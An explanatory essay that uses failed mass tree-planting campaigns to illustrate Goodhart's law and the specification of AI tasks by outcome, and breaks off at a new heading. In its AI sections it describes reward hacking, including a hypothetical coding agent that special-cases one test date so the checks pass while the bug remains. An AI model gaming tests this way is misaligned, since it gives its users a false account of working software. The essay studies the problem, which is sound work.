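# What failed mass tree-planting campaigns teach about specifying tasks by their outcomes

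## How planting drives and AI tasks are specified

A mass tree-planting campaign is an effort by a government, charity or company to plant a very large number of seedlings in a short time. Its sponsors want a forest, or something a forest provides, such as timber, stored carbon, wildlife or income for people who live nearby. A forest takes decades to grow, so the sponsors set a target they can check within the season, most often the number of trees planted. Many campaigns have met such a target and then lost most of their trees. People who build and use artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem. They want software that keeps working, or advice that turns out to be right, but they train and accept the systems on measures available within minutes.

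### How a planting drive runs

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, launched the Green Legacy Initiative, a national planting programme, in 2019. According to New Vision's *Ethiopia launches nationwide campaign to plant 800 million trees in one day* (2026), the country aimed to plant 800 million seedlings on August 3, 2026, and more than eight billion over that rainy season, bringing the programme's total to more than 50 billion. Within two weeks, ECOticias' *Ethiopia put 805 million seedlings in the ground in twelve hours* (2026) reported a count of 805 million seedlings and 26 million participants, or about 31 seedlings each.

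Before a mass planting day, nurseries spend months raising saplings and officials divide the target among government bodies. The Indian state of Uttar Pradesh planned to plant 350 million saplings on July 12, 2026. Prokerala's *57.62 crore saplings prepared in more than 2,600 nurseries across the state* reported that the nurseries had raised 576 million saplings for that day and other events (a crore is ten million). The forest department took 155 million of the target and the rural development department 100 million. Another 24 bodies shared the rest, including the railways with 1.2 million, the defence ministry with 700,000 and the transport department with 300,000. The published list gives only the number of saplings each body is to plant.

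Some drives also set a target for the area planted. The news agency IANS (2026) reported in *Gujarat Targets 5.51 Crore Saplings in Van Mahotsav 2025* that a campaign in western India aimed to plant more than 55.1 million saplings on 74,453 hectares, or about 740 per hectare. Poor planting is less likely to meet both targets than either one alone, since an office that crammed its whole quota of saplings onto a small plot would miss the area target. But neither target measures what happens to the saplings after planting.

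Funding for tree planting tends to come in short instalments. Most projects last one to three years, but most tree species need at least five to grow into trees, according to *From Tree Planting to Tree Growing* (Duguma, Minang and colleagues, 2020), a working paper from the research centre World Agroforestry. A government may pay for planting one year and for nothing the next. Companies that sponsor planting sometimes assume that the state will look after the seedlings, but the state often has too much else to do.

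In the same paper, Duguma and colleagues worked with field staff in The Gambia to estimate the cost of growing one hectare of trees to the point where drought, fire and roaming livestock no longer hold them back. The average across eleven species was $9,538 over eight years, excluding salaries and office costs. The planting year accounted for 38% of that, the next year for 12%, and the remaining six years for half. Watering and protection were among the major costs. A campaign that budgets only for the planting year therefore leaves about $5,900 per hectare unfunded. Gambian costs may be higher than most, since the climate is dry and animals graze freely, but the share of the cost that falls after the planting year matters more here than the total.

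### The chain from money to forest

A planting drive spends money on seedlings and labour, and crews plant the seedlings. Some survive and grow until their crowns meet and shade the soil. Over the following decades, the stand stores carbon, shelters other species and supplies people with wood, food or wages. An evaluator can measure spending and planting at once but has to wait years to measure the later results.

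The table gives the usual wait for each outcome. The waits for survival, canopy and habitat come from *More than just trees* (Le, Smith and colleagues, 2011), a review of how evaluators judge reforestation in tropical developing countries. The wait for carbon is based on the time trees need to mature, as given in DW's *Why do most tree planting campaigns fail?* (2024). The wait for livelihoods follows the World Bank's definition of a longer-term outcome, which Miller and Wahlén use in *Understanding Long-Term Impacts in the Forest Sector* (2015), a study of 80 of the Bank's forestry projects.

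| Link in the chain | What an evaluator measures | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sums spent | Within the budget year |
| Seedlings planted | Number, or hectares covered | Days to weeks |
| Seedlings alive | Survival rate: the share of planted trees alive at a stated date | Months to three years |
| Canopy cover | Share of ground that tree crowns shade | Three to five years for young crowns to close |
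| Carbon | Carbon stored in wood and soil | 20 to 30 years for trees to mature and have a large effect |
| Habitat | Species and forest structure, compared with an intact forest | At least 50 years in the tropics for full recovery, 100 or more elsewhere |
| Livelihoods | Income, jobs, food and fuel for local people | Often 5 to 25 years after the project closes |

The staff of a three-year project can therefore observe survival, and perhaps the start of a canopy, before they move on. Many projects do not get that far. World Resources Institute's *Growing a Tree Doesn’t Stop at Planting* notes that organisations rarely track the key measures of success after planting. Miller and Wahlén cite a similar 2013 finding by the World Bank's own evaluators, that environmental indicators in the bank's forest projects tended to measure effort, such as hectares planted, rather than results.

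Success at one stage also doesn't guarantee success at the next. Seedlings can survive without forming the forest that local wildlife needs, and a mature stand may not benefit the people living nearby. Le and colleagues mention the long controversy in the tropics over single-species plantations of imported eucalyptus as a case where people objected to trees that had survived well.

An output is what the work directly produces and anyone can count immediately, which in a planting drive is seedlings in the ground. An outcome is the later state of the world for which the sponsor ordered the work, here a living forest with its carbon, wildlife and income. The World Bank divides outcomes into intermediate outcomes, longer-term outcomes and impacts, but for most purposes "outcome" covers all three.

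A proxy is a measure used in place of the outcome because it is cheaper or available sooner. The number of seedlings planted measures output, and it becomes a proxy when a minister cites it as evidence of a forest. Survival after three years is also a proxy, though it is much closer to the outcome. A document can be a proxy too. Miller and Wahlén give the example of a forest management plan, which evaluators have taken as a sign that the forest is managed well.

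A specification is a written statement of what to do, what the work must not harm and how the sponsor will judge success. A quota of 300,000 saplings is only part of a full specification, which would also name the species, the sites, the land to leave alone, and the date and method of the count. The acceptance test is the check that work must pass before the sponsor pays for it or puts it into use. For example, a forester might check a random sample of plots one year after planting and approve payment if at least 80% of the seedlings are alive.

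### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people make the measure their target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the original version in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, and the social scientist Donald Campbell described much the same effect in public administration. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) explains why sensible people keep choosing such measures. Easy measures cost little, and quick ones let people learn what the sponsor expects of them. When the outcome comes too late for anyone to observe, an intermediate measure may be the only one available, even if nobody knows how it relates to the goal. After a while, managers forget that the measure was a substitute for the goal.

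*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models the problem simply. Let G(s) be the true worth of a state of the world s, and M(s) the measure. The sponsor cannot act on G directly, so they pick a threshold c and accept any state in which M(s) ≥ c, which is an acceptance test in the sense above. The relation between M and G can fail in four ways.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus chance error, M = G + noise, so selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. The district with the most living seedlings after a month probably also had the best rain that month. If true quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally between districts, a district that scores 20 points above the average will, on average, be only 10 points better than it. A more accurate measure shrinks this gap, but only a perfect one removes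 it.

The extremal variant appears when pressure pushes the measure beyond the range in which people observed it. In villages that plant a few hundred seedlings a day, planting more may well mean that more survive, but during a drive for a national record, people can plant seedlings faster than anyone can water them.

In the causal variant, the sponsor changes the measure without changing what linked it to the goal. Wet districts may both receive more seedlings and grow denser forest, but sending extra seedlings to a dry district raises its seedling count without increasing its rainfall.

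The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. A contractor paid per seedling might clear naturally sprouted young trees to make room for more planting. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

Only this last variant involves anyone working against the sponsor. Each of the others can occur in a forestry department with honest staff and accurate counts, so a fraud audit would find nothing wrong.

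### How an AI system gets its objective

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn to continue text from a vast body of examples. This first training makes a model fluent and knowledgeable but not good at finishing tasks, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The instruction comes later, when a user tells the finished system what to do in ordinary language.

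A grader can be a person, a program or another model. For code, it is often a program that runs the attempt and checks the results. For open-ended answers, developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a reward model to predict those preferences, since no team of people could read every attempt. The reward model is a proxy for quality, and it can go wrong as planting counts do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates the causal variant of this failure with a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model may then learn to favour length itself, and training against it yields longer answers that are no better. AI systems also exploit flaws in their graders, which researchers call reward hacking.

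Before release, the developer runs the model on sets of test tasks, and the customer may then apply an acceptance test to each piece of work. A planting contractor can read the terms of payment and respond to new ones next season, but in an AI system the reward has already shaped the model before the customer's instruction arrives. The customer usually had no part in choosing that reward. A careful instruction can still change what the system does, but the system starts with tendencies that the reward helped to form.

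Suppose a public library's software issues membership cards valid for one year. It crashes when someone joins on February 29, because it looks for the same date a year later, which doesn't exist. Staff who saw the crash in 2024 ask an AI coding agent, a system that can edit and run code by itself, to fix it. They will accept the fix if it passes 60 automatic checks, including a new one that requires a card issued on February 29, 2024 to expire on February 28, 2025.

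The agent could write a general rule that uses February 28 whenever the later year has no February 29. Or it could add a line that returns the expected answer only for the date in the new check. Either repair would pass all 60 checks, but with the second, the software will crash again when the first person tries to join on February 29, 2028.

The changed code is the output here, and the passing checks are a proxy for the outcome, as "planted" is for "forest". The outcome is a library that can still issue cards in three years, after the leap day, new versions of the database and another programmer's changes to the membership rules. Software is easier to test than trees in one respect, because a tester can set the computer's clock to 2028 and see the bad repair fail the same afternoon. But changing the clock won't reveal how the code will cope with the supplier's new versions or the next programmer's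 changes, which the library can only find out when they happen.

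## What happened to the trees

Evidence about planted trees ranges from a union leader's remark a few months after planting to satellite images spanning 27 years. The most famous campaigns are often the least documented. Larger studies better show how many trees die and whether planting adds forest. They also help separate the effect of planting targets from that of drought, grazing and other causes.

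### The famous campaigns

On March 8, 2012, about 7,000 people planted 1,009,029 mangroves in one hour at Ragay, in the Philippine province of Camarines Sur. Mangroves are trees that grow on tropical coasts, where the tide floods the ground. The organisers divided 62 hectares into 2,500 numbered rows and posted 200 supervisors, according to Guinness World Records' *Most mangrove trees planted by a team in one hour*. Each person planted an average of 144 mangroves, or one every 25 seconds. They planted more than six times as densely as village planters in the region normally do. The record was part of a provincial drive to plant 12 million trees by the end of 2012, according to Inquirer's *In Camarines Sur, it took an hour to plant 1M mangroves*.

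Dominic Wodehouse, then a doctoral researcher at Bangor University in Wales, visited the village in May 2016. Press accounts of his survey put survival at the record site below 2%. Wodehouse and Rayment (2019), in *Mangrove area and propagule number planting targets produce sub-optimal rehabilitation*, pool the site with 73 others, so their published averages cannot confirm that figure. They found average survival of 1.4% on mudflats, where villagers made two-thirds of the Philippine planting attempts in the study. If the record site was also a mudflat, one would expect a figure below 2%.

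Turkey's best-known campaign ended in a dispute over how many saplings survived. On November 11, 2019, the country planted 11 million saplings in three hours at 2,023 sites, according to *Türkiye plants millions of trees to set the world record* (2019), a news story from the secretariat of the United Nations convention on desertification. Şükrü Durmuş, the head of a forestry workers' union, later said 90% of the saplings had died in the areas his union inspected, while the government said 95% of the saplings were alive. Duvar English's *90 pct of 11 mln tree saplings planted by gov't 'died'* (2020) attributed the deaths Durmuş reported to planting in the wrong season, and Durmuş also blamed inexperienced planters.

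The two figures differ by more than nine million trees, and no independent body audited the sites at the time. Durmuş spoke of "several areas" out of more than 2,000, and the ministry was judging its own campaign. Both sides could have been reporting honestly if the union had visited the worst sites. A count taken a few months after planting is also weak evidence of whether a forest will grow.

Ethiopia's government has claimed that 84% of the trees planted under its Green Legacy Initiative survived. Here too, the organiser supplied the figure. Its significance depends on how old the trees were when they were counted, since a survival rate that is ordinary after one year would be impressive after five.

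Some organisers of mass plantings in the Philippines report good results. Less than four months after the Camarines Sur record, 39,002 residents of Quezon province planted 2,766,342 mangroves in a day. Galing Pook, a foundation that gives awards to Philippine local governments, reports that 1,775,353 of them, or 64%, reached their second year. The organisers also replaced dead seedlings, so some survivors may not be from the original planting. MindaNews (2026) reports that a charity has planted five million mangroves in the city of Mati since 2020, and that a regional coastal-resource director estimated their survival at 70 to 80%.

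Camarines Sur now advertises a success under the programme that organised the 2012 record. A provincial press release, *Transforming Tinambac's barren coastlines into the largest mangrove plantation in CamSur* (Gallego, 2026), describes a "vast, living wall of mangroves" on former mudflats and abandoned fishponds. Other Philippine sites have fared badly. The mangrove scientist Jurgenne Primavera said that 90% of the seedlings had died at a site in Iloilo province that a government programme had planted six years earlier. She saw only open water when she returned by canoe, according to the BBC's *How phantom forests are used for greenwashing*.

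These accounts show that mass plantings can fail almost completely and that some may succeed, but not how often either happens, because the campaigns are not a representative sample.

### Survival across many sites

Wodehouse and Rayment examined 119 attempts to plant mangroves at 74 sites, in six villages in Thailand and seven in the Philippines. Villagers usually planted in straight lines and marked each plant with a cane, so the researchers could often count the missing plants. Where the sea had removed almost all of them, the researchers asked the planters to point out the boundary and calculated the original number from the area and the spacing. For example, a ten-hectare site with a seedling every two metres would have started with 25,000, so 500 survivors would mean a survival rate of 2%. The researchers needed this method mostly on mudflats. If planters remembered too large an area,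 survival would have looked worse than it was.

Mean survival was 20%, but half of the attempts achieved 10% or less. The researchers left out 22 attempts less than a year old because it was too early to judge them, but kept 14 equally recent ones in which no more than 5% of the plants had survived. Without those 14, the mean would be about 23%. Survival was similar in attempts one to two years old and in older ones, which suggests that most of the deaths came in the first year. These averages give a small village plot the same weight as a site of 50 hectares, so they don't show what share of all the planted mangroves survived.

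Survival depended heavily on where on the shore the mangroves were planted. It averaged 30% in the middle of the mangrove zone, and was 40% in the middle and upper zones where the researchers judged that tides flowed in and drained away freely. Mudflats lie below the mangrove zone and flood at every high tide, which leaves the soil short of oxygen, and waves can wash the young plants out.

Planted trees do better on land. The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (2022) described a study by Lindsay Banin and colleagues that combined records from 176 restoration sites in tropical and subtropical Asia. On average, 18% of the saplings died within a year and 44% within five years. If those averages came from a single group of trees, about 9% of the remaining trees would have died each year over the next four years. Deaths slowed after the first year but continued after most short projects would have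 closed.

An 84% survival rate in Ethiopia would be ordinary for one-year-old trees, which average 82% in Asia, but far above average for five-year-old trees, which average 56% there. This is only a rough check because climate and species differ between the two regions.

Survival also varied widely between sites. At some Asian sites more than 80% of the trees were alive after five years, and at others a similar share had died. Saplings had a roughly 20% higher chance of survival where some mature trees remained than on fully cleared land. Co-author David Burslem pointed out that planting is therefore riskiest on the sites that need it most. The team also found some evidence that planted sites gained forest cover faster than sites left to regrow on their own, so high mortality alone doesn't make planting pointless.

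### Canopy cover in Himachal Pradesh

A survival rate can't show how much forest a project added, because some of the land might have grown trees anyway. Measuring the gain requires an estimate of what would have happened without the planting, called the counterfactual. Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021) estimated this for the Kangra district of Himachal Pradesh, in northern India, in *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*. They randomly chose 60 panchayats (elected local councils that each cover a few villages), mapped 430 plantations there with residents' help, and measured tree cover in satellite images from six dates between 1991 and 2018.

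Their method, called an event study, lines up the plantations by the number of years before or after planting. In simplified form, the model is

y = α + f(τ) + θ + ε

where y is the share of a plantation under dense canopy in a given year, and τ is the number of years since planting, which is negative for land that foresters have yet to plant. The function f(τ) is the effect the researchers want to estimate. The term θ captures anything that affected the whole panchayat in that year, such as a drought, α is a constant and ε is the remaining error. The researchers also adjusted for slope, elevation, size and distance from a road.

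Suppose one panchayat has three plots in the 2009 image. Foresters planted one in 1994 and another in 2008, and will plant the third in 2015. If planting adds canopy, the 1994 plot should have more than the other two, after the adjustments for terrain and roads. A dry spring in 2009 would affect all three plots, so it wouldn't distort the comparison. Foresters eventually planted every plot in the study, so it avoids comparing plantations with land they had rejected as unsuitable.

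Coleman and colleagues found no average gain in canopy. Plantations more than 20 years old had about as much dense canopy as newly planted land, and the trend after planting was statistically indistinguishable from the trend before it. Broadleaf trees, which local people prefer for firewood and animal fodder, covered about 10% less of the land in 20-year-old plantations than in new ones. The evidence for that decline is weaker because it comes from a model that assumes a steady change with age, while separate estimates for each age became statistically significant only at around 20 years.

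Planting might have stopped a decline that would otherwise have continued. The researchers checked whether canopy had been falling strongly before planting and then levelled off, and they found no such pattern. Other statistical methods gave similar results.

The study could still miss some kinds of growth. It counted land as canopy only where tree crowns covered more than 40% of the ground, so a plot that went from 10% to 35%, or from 50% to 80%, would show no gain. The older images were harder to classify, and there were none between 1998 and 2009. If foresters had planted the barest land first, the older plots would have started with less canopy, which could hide some of their later growth. Because residents helped to list the plantations, the study may also have missed some that failed completely and were forgotten, which would make planting look better than it was.

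Local benefits were also modest. Of 2,400 households surveyed, 42% used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9% of those households rated their dependence on plantations as medium or high.

Kangra should have been a good place to plant trees. The state government works comparatively well, local people help manage the forests, and their rights to use the land are clear. Coleman and colleagues therefore doubt that similar programmes succeed widely elsewhere in India. But their estimate is an average for one district, so some plantations there may have done well.

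### Eight Indian programmes

A 2026 study by Spriha Pandey and colleagues covered all of India but in less detail. They compared spending on eight government programmes between 2013 and 2019 with the change in tree cover four years after the spending, according to Dartmouth's *New study quantifies the impact of tree planting programs*. They looked only at trees outside forests, including scattered trees on farms.

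Only the Sub-Mission on Agroforestry, which supports farmers who grow trees alongside crops or animals, had a strong and consistent positive association with tree cover. The other programmes had little association or a negative one. Those with a negative association included the National Afforestation Programme and the Green India Mission, the country's main programmes for increasing tree cover.

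Two features of the agroforestry scheme may explain its better result. States must work out what suits their conditions and submit a plan before they receive money, whereas other programmes give them money they must spend by a deadline. Farmers can also choose how and where to plant, and they benefit from the trees. Pushpendra Rana, a forest officer in Himachal Pradesh, told Mongabay India that farmers in successful areas can see what they will gain from growing a plant for five to ten years.

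The study doesn't establish that the scheme caused the gain. The researchers had spending data only for whole states, so they could not account for local soil, weather or social conditions. States where farmers already wanted more trees may have asked for more of the money. The negative results could also have other explanations. One of the eight programmes pays for planting to replace cleared forest, so a state that loses more trees may receive more money. A programme that plants mainly inside legally defined forests could succeed there without affecting a measure of trees outside them.

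### Did planting targets cause the failures?

The clearest evidence against targets comes from where mangroves were planted. Wodehouse and Rayment report that the Philippine environment department gives its field offices quotas for the area to plant. Land higher up the shore often has competing claimants, and much of it has become fishponds. Mudflats are large and rarely have an owner who might object, so offices under pressure to find enough land send planters there. Thai offices worked mainly to targets for the number of mangroves planted, which they could meet on a smaller plot by planting more densely. Only 7 of the 75 Thai planting attempts were on mudflats, compared with 29 of the 44 Philippine ones. Mean survival was 26% in Thailand and 11% in the Philippines.

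Interviews with the planters support this account. Wodehouse (2020), in *Towards successful community mangrove management and rehabilitation*, compared the four villages with the best survival to the four with the worst. In the worse group, 53% of the planters said they had chosen a site because the space was available, compared with 25% in the better group. Philippine villagers also had a financial reason to plant on mudflats, since the government paid them to plant and then to replace what died, and village leaders wanted to keep this income.

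Many people planted on mudflats because they thought it would work. In a written test, 64% of villagers and 77% of government mangrove officers called mudflats suitable for planting, and 35% of those who had planted on them believed their own planting had succeeded. Even if a sponsor had dropped the area quota, officers would still have recommended the wrong sites. Knowledge alone wasn't enough either, since about 14% of the planters said they had known at the time that their seedlings would die. Nearly all of them were working on mudflats.

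Area quotas help to explain the worst failures, but most of the deaths elsewhere must have had other causes. Without the mudflat attempts, mean survival across the study would rise only from 20% to about 29%. Even on the well-drained sites higher up the shore, 60% of the plants died.

Weather is one possible explanation for the failures. An El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that alters rainfall around the world, reduced rainfall during part of the mangrove fieldwork. But organisers often choose planting dates that put seedlings at greater risk from dry weather. Thai villagers said that 41% of their planting events marked national holidays, and Philippine planters said that more than half of theirs were timed around practical matters such as when the money arrived. Only a third of the villagers and officers knew that mangroves do better if planted in the rainy season. Drought is a less convincing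 explanation for the result in Kangra, where foresters established the plantations over five decades. A dry spell could have killed one year's seedlings, but only many such years could have cancelled out the average gain.

Grazing could account for part of the Kangra result. The forest department fences new plantations for five years, but some communities removed the fences early and let their animals in. The researchers didn't estimate how many trees died as a result.

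A lack of maintenance money matters more in some places than in others. Duguma and colleagues estimated that half the cost of growing trees in the Gambia came after the second year. Trees kept dying at the Asian restoration sites, which is consistent with a lack of later care, although Banin also mentions the choice of species, site conditions and extreme weather. Most mangroves died in their first year, so money for the third would have come too late, but more care early on could have helped. Thai volunteers enjoyed planting but found weeding a chore, and governments were less willing to fund weeding than planting.

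Uncertain land rights can push planting onto poor sites, as they did on Philippine mudflats. But planting also failed to add canopy in Kangra, where people's rights were clear, so uncertain rights can't be the whole explanation. Most planting in Kangra was on land that already had some trees, because farms and pastures occupied much of the rest. Foresters also had planting targets to meet, and some may have chosen species of little use to villagers because those trees were more likely to survive neglect. The study didn't measure how much each factor contributed.

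Corruption is the hardest cause to assess. The researchers in Kangra and on the mangrove coasts visited the sites with local people, so those plantations were not entirely made up. But someone could have bought fewer seedlings than the accounts showed. On a mudflat where the sea had left no trace of the planting, a visitor could not tell whether a missing seedling had died or had never been planted. Neither study investigated whether this had happened, so the share of failures due to corruption remains unknown.

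### What a better specification could have prevented

A sponsor could have prevented many of these failures by stating where planting was allowed. Wodehouse and Rayment judged that only 16% of the mangrove attempts were both necessary and on suitable land. Another 37% were on sites that would have recovered without planting, and 47% were in places that would never become mangrove forest. These are one team's judgements, based on visible signs such as soil, tides and young wild plants, which a forester could have checked before planting.

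Rana told Mongabay India that about half of the spending on tree planting in Himachal Pradesh went to land that already had tree cover or had unsuitable conditions. He also co-authored the Kangra study, so this finding isn't entirely independent. If planters had been required to record existing trees first, the records would have shown that much of that spending was unlikely to add forest.

A specification could also have named suitable species and set the planting season, which might have helped in Turkey if the union was right about the cause. In most of their attempts, villagers in Thailand and the Philippines planted a single group of mangroves, *Rhizophora*, whose long seedlings are easy to collect and need no nursery. They planted it even on mudflats where it was unlikely to take root. A different species would not have saved the mudflat sites, but it could have helped on land at the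 upper edge of the mangrove zone.

To prevent other failures, written terms would have needed money or authority behind them. A contract can require a fence for five years, but someone must repair the fence and persuade herders to keep their animals out. It can require care after a drought, but that doesn't ensure that the trees survive the drought. A planting contract also can't settle who owns an abandoned fishpond.

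Published advice has not been enough to change practice. Wodehouse and Rayment note that scientists, restoration manuals and the national press had already warned against planting on Philippine mudflats. In 2026, an official at the country's environment department was still asking how to get well-meaning planters to follow the science, according to the Inquirer's *When mangrove planting goes wrong*. Advice has little effect on an office that must fill an area quota and has no other land to plant. In *To Plant or Not to Plant?*, Wetlands International therefore asks funders to stop defining success by the number of seedlings planted.

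### How typical the famous failures are

The famous failures make survival rates for trees planted on land look lower than they usually are. Survival below 2% in Camarines Sur and the union's figure of 10% in Turkey are far below the Asian average of 56% after five years. Campaigns tend to become famous for setting a record or failing badly, and record attempts reward speed over care. The distortion is smaller for Philippine mangroves, because earlier studies cited by Wodehouse and Rayment put their survival at 10 to 20%. Camarines Sur was therefore an extreme case in a country where most planted mangroves die.

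Research samples, by contrast, may overstate survival. The Asian study could include five-year figures only from sites where somebody had returned to count the trees, and projects that pay for such visits probably also take better care of their seedlings. Survival in a drive that plants hundreds of millions of seedlings in a day could therefore be well below 56%.

The Kangra study is less vulnerable to this problem because the researchers drew the panchayats at random. It also suggests a failure that is harder to notice than the one in Camarines Sur. Many of the Kangra trees may have lived. A forester could truthfully have reported good survival on land that was already wooded, even though planting had added no measurable canopy.

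## Stating the goal and what must not be lost

Even a campaign that keeps most of its trees alive can fail if they replace something more valuable. Tree-planting campaigns in Chile, China and northern India each harmed something their instructions didn't protect.

### Healthy trees in the wrong place

From 1974 to 2012, Chile's Decree Law 701 paid landowners 75% of the cost of planting trees and supported the later management of their plantations. Its aims were economic and environmental. The law restricted subsidies on land that already had forest, but enforcement was weak and had little funding. Some owners got around the rule by clearing native forest, farming the land for a while and then planting it with commercial trees.

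UC Santa Barbara's *Forgetting the Forest for the Trees* describes how Robert Heilmayr and colleagues estimated the subsidies' effects. They mapped land use in central and southern Chile between 1986 and 2011 and modelled how owners responded to the profits from each use. They then simulated the period with the subsidies as they were, without subsidies, and with subsidies that owners could not use to replace native forest.

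Plantations expanded by about 1.27 million hectares in the simulation with subsidies, but most of that growth would have happened anyway because plantations were profitable. The subsidies added only about 42,000 hectares of plantations and reduced native forest by about 12,000 hectares. Government records showed payments for 912,000 hectares, so crediting the law with every subsidized hectare would overstate its effect on plantation area by a factor of about 22.

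The extra plantations stored no more carbon overall. In the southern region of Los Ríos, native forest holds about 146 tonnes of carbon per hectare above ground, compared with an average of 37 tonnes in a plantation over its harvest cycle. The researchers estimated that the subsidies reduced stored carbon across the study area by 46,000 tonnes, give or take 87,000, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The subsidies also slightly reduced biodiversity.

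If native forest had been fully protected, the subsidies would have added about 29,000 hectares of plantation instead of 42,000, but carbon storage would have risen by 573,000 tonnes and the loss of biodiversity would have been 78% smaller. A little native forest would still have been lost, because some plantations took over shrubland and farmland where it would have regrown. These are simulated effects. The researchers didn't know which properties had received money, so they assumed that owners responded to a subsidy as they would to any other increase in profit.

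China's Grain for Green programme began in 1999, mainly to control soil erosion. It pays rural households to turn sloping cropland and scrubland into forest, shrubs or grass, and by 2013 it had created 27.8 million hectares of forest. *Opportunities for biodiversity gains under the world's largest reforestation programme* (Hua, Wang et al., 2016) compiles published reports from 202 places. Households had planted single-species stands in 166 places, and native forest was reported in only three.

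The researchers also surveyed birds and bees in Sichuan province. Single-species stands generally had as many bird species as cropland or fewer, whereas mixed stands of two to five tree species had 25 to 41% more outside the breeding season. Except in eucalyptus stands, the planted forests had 87 to 92% fewer bee species than cropland. The comparison with cropland is imperfect because the researchers used flatter fields, as the programme had left little sloping cropland to survey.

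Grain for Green treated biodiversity as a secondary aim, so it may still have succeeded at controlling erosion. But planting mixed stands could have helped birds at little cost. Hua and colleagues interviewed 166 households and found that mixed stands earned about as much as single-species ones. Native forest would have cost households more, about $431 per hectare a year if they earned nothing from it.

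Planting trees can also damage places that were never forest, such as natural grasslands and savannahs, which have their own plants and animals. Stanford University's *Poorly designed tree-planting campaigns could do more harm than good* warns that planting there reduces the benefit of the new trees. India's national forest policy set a target of two-thirds tree and forest cover in the Himalayas. The science magazine Eos reported on a later study of Himachal Pradesh, which found that only a third of the state could feasibly be forest after excluding grassland, farmland, built-up areas, snow and high ground. Officials therefore could not meet the target there without planting on land that should have been off limits.

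Rana, Fleischman and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting wasteful spending in tree planting programs in Indian Himalaya*, examined where the same state spent $5.67 million on 2,024 plantations between 2016 and 2019. Only 14% of the money went to open forest, where tree crowns cover 10 to 40% of the ground and where they expected planting to do the most good. About 38% went to forest that already had more than 40% cover, and 48% went to land classed as unproductive and not forest. They counted planting in both of these places as probably wasteful.

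The 38% is strong evidence of poor site choice. However, the researchers knew which forest tract each plantation was in but not its exact boundaries, so some of those plantations may have filled clearings. The 48% is harder to interpret, since a campaign to add forest has to plant where there are few trees. That money was wasted only if the trees couldn't survive or the land was better left open.

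The researchers trained a machine-learning model on past changes in 16,674 forest tracts to predict losses. They found that 60% of the spending went to tracts where the model predicted that tree cover was more likely than not to decline. But the model was right only 64% of the time when they tested it, and they didn't check whether the new trees had died.

The choice of species also suggests that the department had lost sight of the purpose. Between 1950 and 2017, it planted 285,628 hectares of chir pine and only 2,494 hectares of ban oak, one of the broadleaf trees that villagers prefer. Pine is easier to propagate, but the state has banned commercial felling since 1986, so people gain little from its timber. This pattern fits the decline in broadleaf cover that Coleman and colleagues found in Kangra.

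### Why the part left out suffers

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained how paying for one part of a job can harm the rest. In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and an employer can measure only some of the results. A simple contract pays

w = αx + β

where x is the measured result, α is the rate of pay for it and β is a fixed wage.

Suppose a planting crew will work eight hours for a fixed wage, and will spend three of them preparing the soil if the employer asks. The employer can count seedlings but can't judge the preparation. If the employer pays per seedling, the crew stops preparing the soil, because each hour moved from preparation to planting earns more money and takes no extra effort. If seedlings die without preparation, the employer does better with a fixed wage and no payment per seedling.

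This result holds only if the crew does some work without incentive pay, the two tasks compete for the same effort, and the unmeasured task is essential and impossible to measure. If preparing the soil made planting faster, paying per seedling would do less harm and could even encourage preparation. A crew that cared about its reputation might also keep preparing the soil for less money.

Land in Chile corresponds to effort in the model, because an owner couldn't use the same hectare for both a plantation and native forest. The subsidy made only the plantation more profitable.

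*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI. An AI system doesn't need wages, but it must divide limited computing power among the different aspects of its work. If the evaluation partly determines its behaviour but misses some of those aspects, the system will put less effort into them than its designer wants.

Wang and Huang also argue that gaps in evaluation grow as an agent gains tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. Ten tools require 55 checks (ten single uses and 45 pairs), while 20 tools require 210 (20 single uses and 190 pairs). If evaluators can run only three checks per tool, their coverage falls from 55% (30 of 55) to 29% (60 of 210). This assumes that every pair needs its own check, but in practice one rule against deleting records could cover many pairs.

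*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an AI system's objective omits some of what people value. Its example is a system that recommends online content, whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, but users' attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100.

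Suppose A, B, C and D start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, for a total value of 18, and none can fall below zero. The designers tell the system to maximise only A + B, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. The highest possible score is about 14.1, with A and B at about 7.1 each and C and D at zero. The score rises from 6 to 14.1, but the total value falls from 18 to 14.1. An equal split of 5 each would have given a total of 20.

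The early changes can still be beneficial, because some capacity is unused at the start and a small loss of diversity may be worth a larger gain in revenue. The harm comes from continuing after the losses outweigh the gains.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result. A system that keeps maximising a fixed objective can eventually push the true value below any chosen level if the objective omits something people value. This requires that people always want more of each feature and that all the features draw on limited resources. For any level of value, the set of possible states at least that good must also be closed and bounded, which roughly means that no feature can change without limit before the state becomes impossible or undesirable. Finally, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the example, diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero,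 which limits the loss.

A planting drive that stops at one million trees applies less pressure than the theorem assumes. An instruction to plant as many trees as possible comes closer to the theorem's assumption, especially if the sponsor never revises that instruction.

### Rewriting two instructions

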